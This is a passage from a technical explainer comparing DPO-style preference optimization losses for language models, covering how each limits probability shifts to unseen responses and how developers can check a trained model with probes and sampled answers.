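The gains in answer quality were less clear. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of $f$ on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Seven settings beat DPO's 6.51 for Llama 3-8B, and three beat DPO's 6.88 for Qwen 2-7B. With so many settings, some would probably beat DPO by chance. DPO-Shift won more clearly in direct comparisons when $f$ was near 1, but the judging criteria included closeness to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method that keeps the chosen responses likely.

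### Fixing both probabilities in the pair

Other methods add a second constraint on each pair, so that the loss determines both responses' probabilities and not only their ratio. Cal-DPO adds squared penalties that pull the chosen response's implicit reward toward 1/2 and the rejected one's toward −1/2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the targets are log-probabilities 5 above and 5 below the reference model's. Every pair gets the same targets, however much its responses differ in quality.

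Asadi and colleagues' method, C2-DPO, limits how far the pair can move together. It picks an increasing function $\varphi$ and requires

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is fixed, so one probability can rise only if the other falls. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a model meets this constraint and reaches a finite target margin, the chosen response ends up more probable than under the reference model and the rejected response less probable.

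Two versions of the constraint were tested. The logarithmic version keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities constant, and the identity version keeps the sum of the probabilities constant. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one, and training reaches a margin of 1 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The logarithmic constraint gives −45 and −53. Two long responses with separate logits would move the same way, so the constraint cancels the part of the pair's movement that comes from shared parameters. The identity constraint gives −47.9 and −55.9, because the chosen response's probability can rise only by as much as the rejected one's falls. If the reference values were −40 and −60 instead, the chosen response's probability could barely rise.

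In training, C2-DPO replaces the strict constraint with a penalty. For the logarithmic version, the added term is

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Asadi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002, which makes the penalty tiny when log-probabilities change little. If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell by 11.90 and 26.35, the average drops in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, the penalty would be 0.29.

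Zephyr-7B models trained with C2-DPO gave better answers than one trained with DPO on 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was true for both constraints, with either squared or absolute penalties, and the logarithmic constraint did best. C2-DPO also scored higher than DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on MT-Bench, and it outperformed DPO when used to train a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model.

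Neither constraint determines how unseen responses share the remaining probability. In the four-response example, the identity constraint keeps the pair's total at 0.5, but the other 0.5 could still go almost entirely to U.

### Side effects at equal margins

Mouiche and Bahi tested several of these losses on Pythia-410M with the Anthropic-HH data. The table shows the average change in the margin (in log units, without the factor $\beta$) and in the log-probabilities of chosen responses and unrelated text.

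| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| DPO after imitating both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| DPO with a gate on the rejected response | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |

IPO and gated DPO reached the same margin, but the likelihood of unrelated text fell more than five times as far under IPO. The gate therefore does more than stop training early. The comparison with plain DPO alone could not show this. When the model was first trained to imitate both responses, DPO reached nearly the same margin with far larger side effects.

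Cal-DPO constrains only the two responses in each training pair, but it also greatly reduced the drop in the probability of unrelated text. Parameter changes that make both responses in a pair less likely also make other text less likely, so limiting how far the pair falls together can protect responses that don't appear in the loss. This protection depends on how the network generalizes, and the tests on unrelated text don't show whether harmful responses became more likely.

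DPO-Shift greatly improved perplexity in Yang and colleagues' experiment but barely helped in Mouiche and Bahi's, which used a much smaller model, different data and five or six epochs instead of one. The choice of $f$ may also have differed.

The evidence on answer quality is limited. The gated versions of four losses won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with the ungated versions, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

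### A divergence that doesn't reward a joint fall

When the KL penalty is computed only on the two responses in a training pair, a model can lower it by reducing both responses' probabilities to 37% of their reference values. SquaredPO, a method by Pipano and colleagues, replaces KL's function $t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$.

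Their derivation replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss with the derivative of this function, so the score of a response becomes

$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}$$

The result resembles DPO with a separate effective $\beta$ for each response, equal to $\beta/t$. A response's effective $\beta$ grows when the response loses probability. The method adds no further constant to tune.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for up to four epochs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's. The middle column shows results for $\chi$PO, an earlier method that also changes the divergence.

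| Epochs | SquaredPO | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but at about 51% it was hardly better than the starting model. After one epoch, its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were almost the same as DPO's. Pipano and colleagues used settings that are standard for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

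Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

The effective $\beta$ may explain this. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in these experiments, DPO's loss falls to 0.01 only when the two log-ratios differ by 460. SquaredPO reaches that loss when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by only 4.6 and the chosen one's is unchanged, so its updates fade after a small change in the probabilities. If both probabilities then fell by another factor of ten, the margin would grow from 4.6 to about 69, so the loss does not penalize a joint fall. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their condition on the divergence is necessary for preventing displacement, but did not prove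 that it is sufficient.

### A penalty for losing the reference model's answers

A method can protect responses outside the pair by including some of them in the loss. Fisch and colleagues add a forward KL penalty to DPO:

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

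This penalty averages over the reference model's responses, not the trained model's as in RLHF. Minimizing it amounts to imitating responses sampled from the reference model. Developers can generate these samples once before training, but the model must then process them in addition to the preference pairs.

In the four-response example, the forward KL divergence is 0.77 for model A and 1.67 for model B, so the penalty is smaller for model A, which gives the chosen response more probability. The forward penalty is much less sensitive to new behaviour than the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. If a harmful response's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in ten, and the probabilities of all other responses fall in proportion, the RLHF divergence rises to 1.52 but the forward divergence rises to only 0.11, because the reference model almost never produces that response. A forward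 penalty therefore mainly preserves good answers the model already gives, and only weakly discourages rare responses from becoming common.

In the experiment with skewed summary lengths, ordinary DPO with this penalty added did no better than the methods that used a reward model. The penalty's weight was small, rising from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training. Fisch and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries rather than changes in probability.

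### Reward distillation

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal replaces the preference label with a target from a reward model $r$. For any two responses to a prompt, the loss is

$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(s_\theta(x,y_1) - s_\theta(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward difference of 1 gives a target of 10 for the difference in log-ratios, and the loss rises if the difference in log-ratios goes past that target. The responses need no human labels, so developers can add any responses the reward model can score. They can compute the scores before training, and scoring a response is much faster than generating one.

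The loss constrains only differences between the responses in a pair, so if the pairs cover few responses, both members of a pair can still lose probability together, as under DPO. Fisch and colleagues used the loss on the existing preference pairs, so their experiments test better targets for seen responses but don't test wider coverage.

In the length experiment by Fisch and colleagues, the best form of distillation depended on the skew in the training data. Distilling a single reward model worked best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the training comparisons. They had won 61% before the data was skewed. Distilling five reward models with the forward KL penalty generally worked best when shorter summaries won at least half. The five were trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. Each batch used whichever reward model best matched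 the language model's current implicit rewards. When the training data favoured short summaries, this was often a reward model trained on data that favoured long ones.

An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training did not improve results. The method therefore needed reward models with different biases, and building them required knowing that length was the problem. On the helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. Distilling a single reward model tied exactly with DPO.

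### Pooling all unseen responses

The regularizer that Guo and colleagues found in the DPO loss would determine every probability if it covered every response. Their practical method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), treats all unseen responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, so the model doesn't need to generate anything and the extra computation is negligible.

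For preference pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with additional comparisons between each labelled response and the pool. PRO treats these comparisons as ties, so their loss is lowest when the labelled response and the pool have the same implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses fall together, both move away from the pool's and this loss rises. PRO fixes the pool's total probability but not how it is divided among the responses in the pool, which Guo and colleagues accept as a consequence of the approximation. They argue that this limitation matters less than DPO's problem, because the fixed total limits how likely any single response in the pool can become and most unseen responses start out extremely unlikely.

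Fixing the pool's total probability only weakly limits the individual responses in it when responses are long. If the pool holds 99.99999996% of the probability before training, one response in it could rise to nearly 100% without changing the total. The pool's implicit reward also stays at almost zero, so the ties pull the implicit rewards of the labelled responses toward zero. For long responses, PRO therefore acts much like Cal-DPO and C2-DPO, which also fix the probabilities of the pair.

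When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with DPO, the model's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell sharply. With PRO, answer length and win rate stayed near their first measured values. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 19.2 for DPO. PRO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was also higher, at 20.2 compared with 18.4, but the two methods' TruthfulQA scores were nearly the same. These are each method's best results over five values of $\beta$.

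An experiment with very few good examples gives the clearest evidence about unseen text. PRO can also train on single responses labelled good or bad, and Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good ones. Training then mostly lowered the probability of responses, and the model began to write repeated and meaningless tokens. Its win rate was 5.6%, and multiplying $\beta$ by 10 or 100 did not solve the problem. Raising the regularizer's weight from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, slightly above the 53.4% with all the data. At a weight of 25, the win rate fell to 52.0%.

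### The nearest counterpart to uniform negatives

A recommender trained with uniform negatives can lower the score of any item in the catalogue. The complete regularizer behind PRO comes closest to this because it would include every response. But it pulls all implicit rewards toward one another, as iALS pulls all scores toward zero, and doesn't place random responses below the chosen one. Pooling then removes the separate term for each response. Uniform negatives at Google Play could demote particular apps because each app had its own term.

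A forward KL penalty also uses broadly drawn responses, but it penalizes lowering their probability. Fresh preference pairs can lower the probability of new mistakes, but they are drawn from the model's current output, so they are closer to SPRec's self-play negatives than to uniformly sampled ones.

None of the experiments with these losses adds rejected responses from a broad range of sources to ordinary preference pairs, so none directly tests the remedy from recommender systems. S-DPO trains a language model against random titles, but its responses come from a fixed catalogue of items. A direct test for open-ended answers would keep the original pairs, add plausible answers from other models as extra rejected responses in varying proportions, and track bad answers that appear in no pair. A control run with the same number of extra ordinary pairs would separate the effect of wider coverage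 from that of more training.

### Checking a trained model

Because none of these methods controls every unseen response, developers still need to test the trained model. They can start by recording the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, on pairs held out from training. A growing margin doesn't show whether the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 or fallen by 12. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens makes long and short responses comparable. Pipano and colleagues found that log-probabilities kept falling from epoch to epoch, which suggests checking early in training.

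Next, developers score probes, which are responses they write or sample before training and never train on. Useful probes include paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses, answers with the opposite meaning and answers the reference model often gives. The table shows an invented example in which a user asks whether to mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bathroom.

| Response (invented data) | Role | Log-probability before | After | Change |
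|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, together they give off a toxic gas." | Chosen | −18 | −21 | −3 |
| "No, I wouldn't recommend it." | Rejected | −14 | −29 | −15 |
| "No, mixing them makes poisonous fumes." | Paraphrase of chosen | −19 | −23 | −4 |
| "No, that isn't a good idea." | Paraphrase of rejected | −15 | −28 | −13 |
| "No, never mix them." | Common reference answer | −5 | −12 | −7 |
| "Yes, that works well." | Opposite | −16 | −7 | +9 |

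After training, every safe answer in the table is less likely, while the dangerous one has gone from about one in 9 million to one in 1,100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26, so these two metrics alone would suggest that training succeeded. The drop of 3 in the chosen response's log-probability is a warning, but only the last row shows that a harmful answer became more likely.

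Probes can reveal only the changes that developers thought to look for. To find others, developers can sample answers from the trained model and score each one under both the trained model and the reference model. The average log-ratio gives the KL estimate described earlier, and sorting the samples by log-ratio shows which answers gained most. Asadi and colleagues note that researchers still don't clearly understand which kinds of response gain probability during DPO, and sorted lists like these would help.

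The KL estimate measures only how far the model has moved, so people or a judge model must also grade the samples to determine whether it has improved. A judge that didn't label the training pairs is less likely to share the labeller's biases. Answer length is another useful signal that is easy to measure, since it rose sharply as DPO's win rate fell in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The prompts should also include types of task that were absent from training, because online DPO on general instructions made a model much worse at mathematics.

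Sampling and probes can each catch problems that the other misses. In the invented example, 32 samples would miss the exact sentence "Yes, that works well" 97% of the time, and it would take about 3,300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The probe immediately detects a rise in that sentence's probability. But a model can recommend the mixture in many different words, and one probe can't show how often it does so. Grading samples measures the total rate of dangerous advice, whatever its wording.
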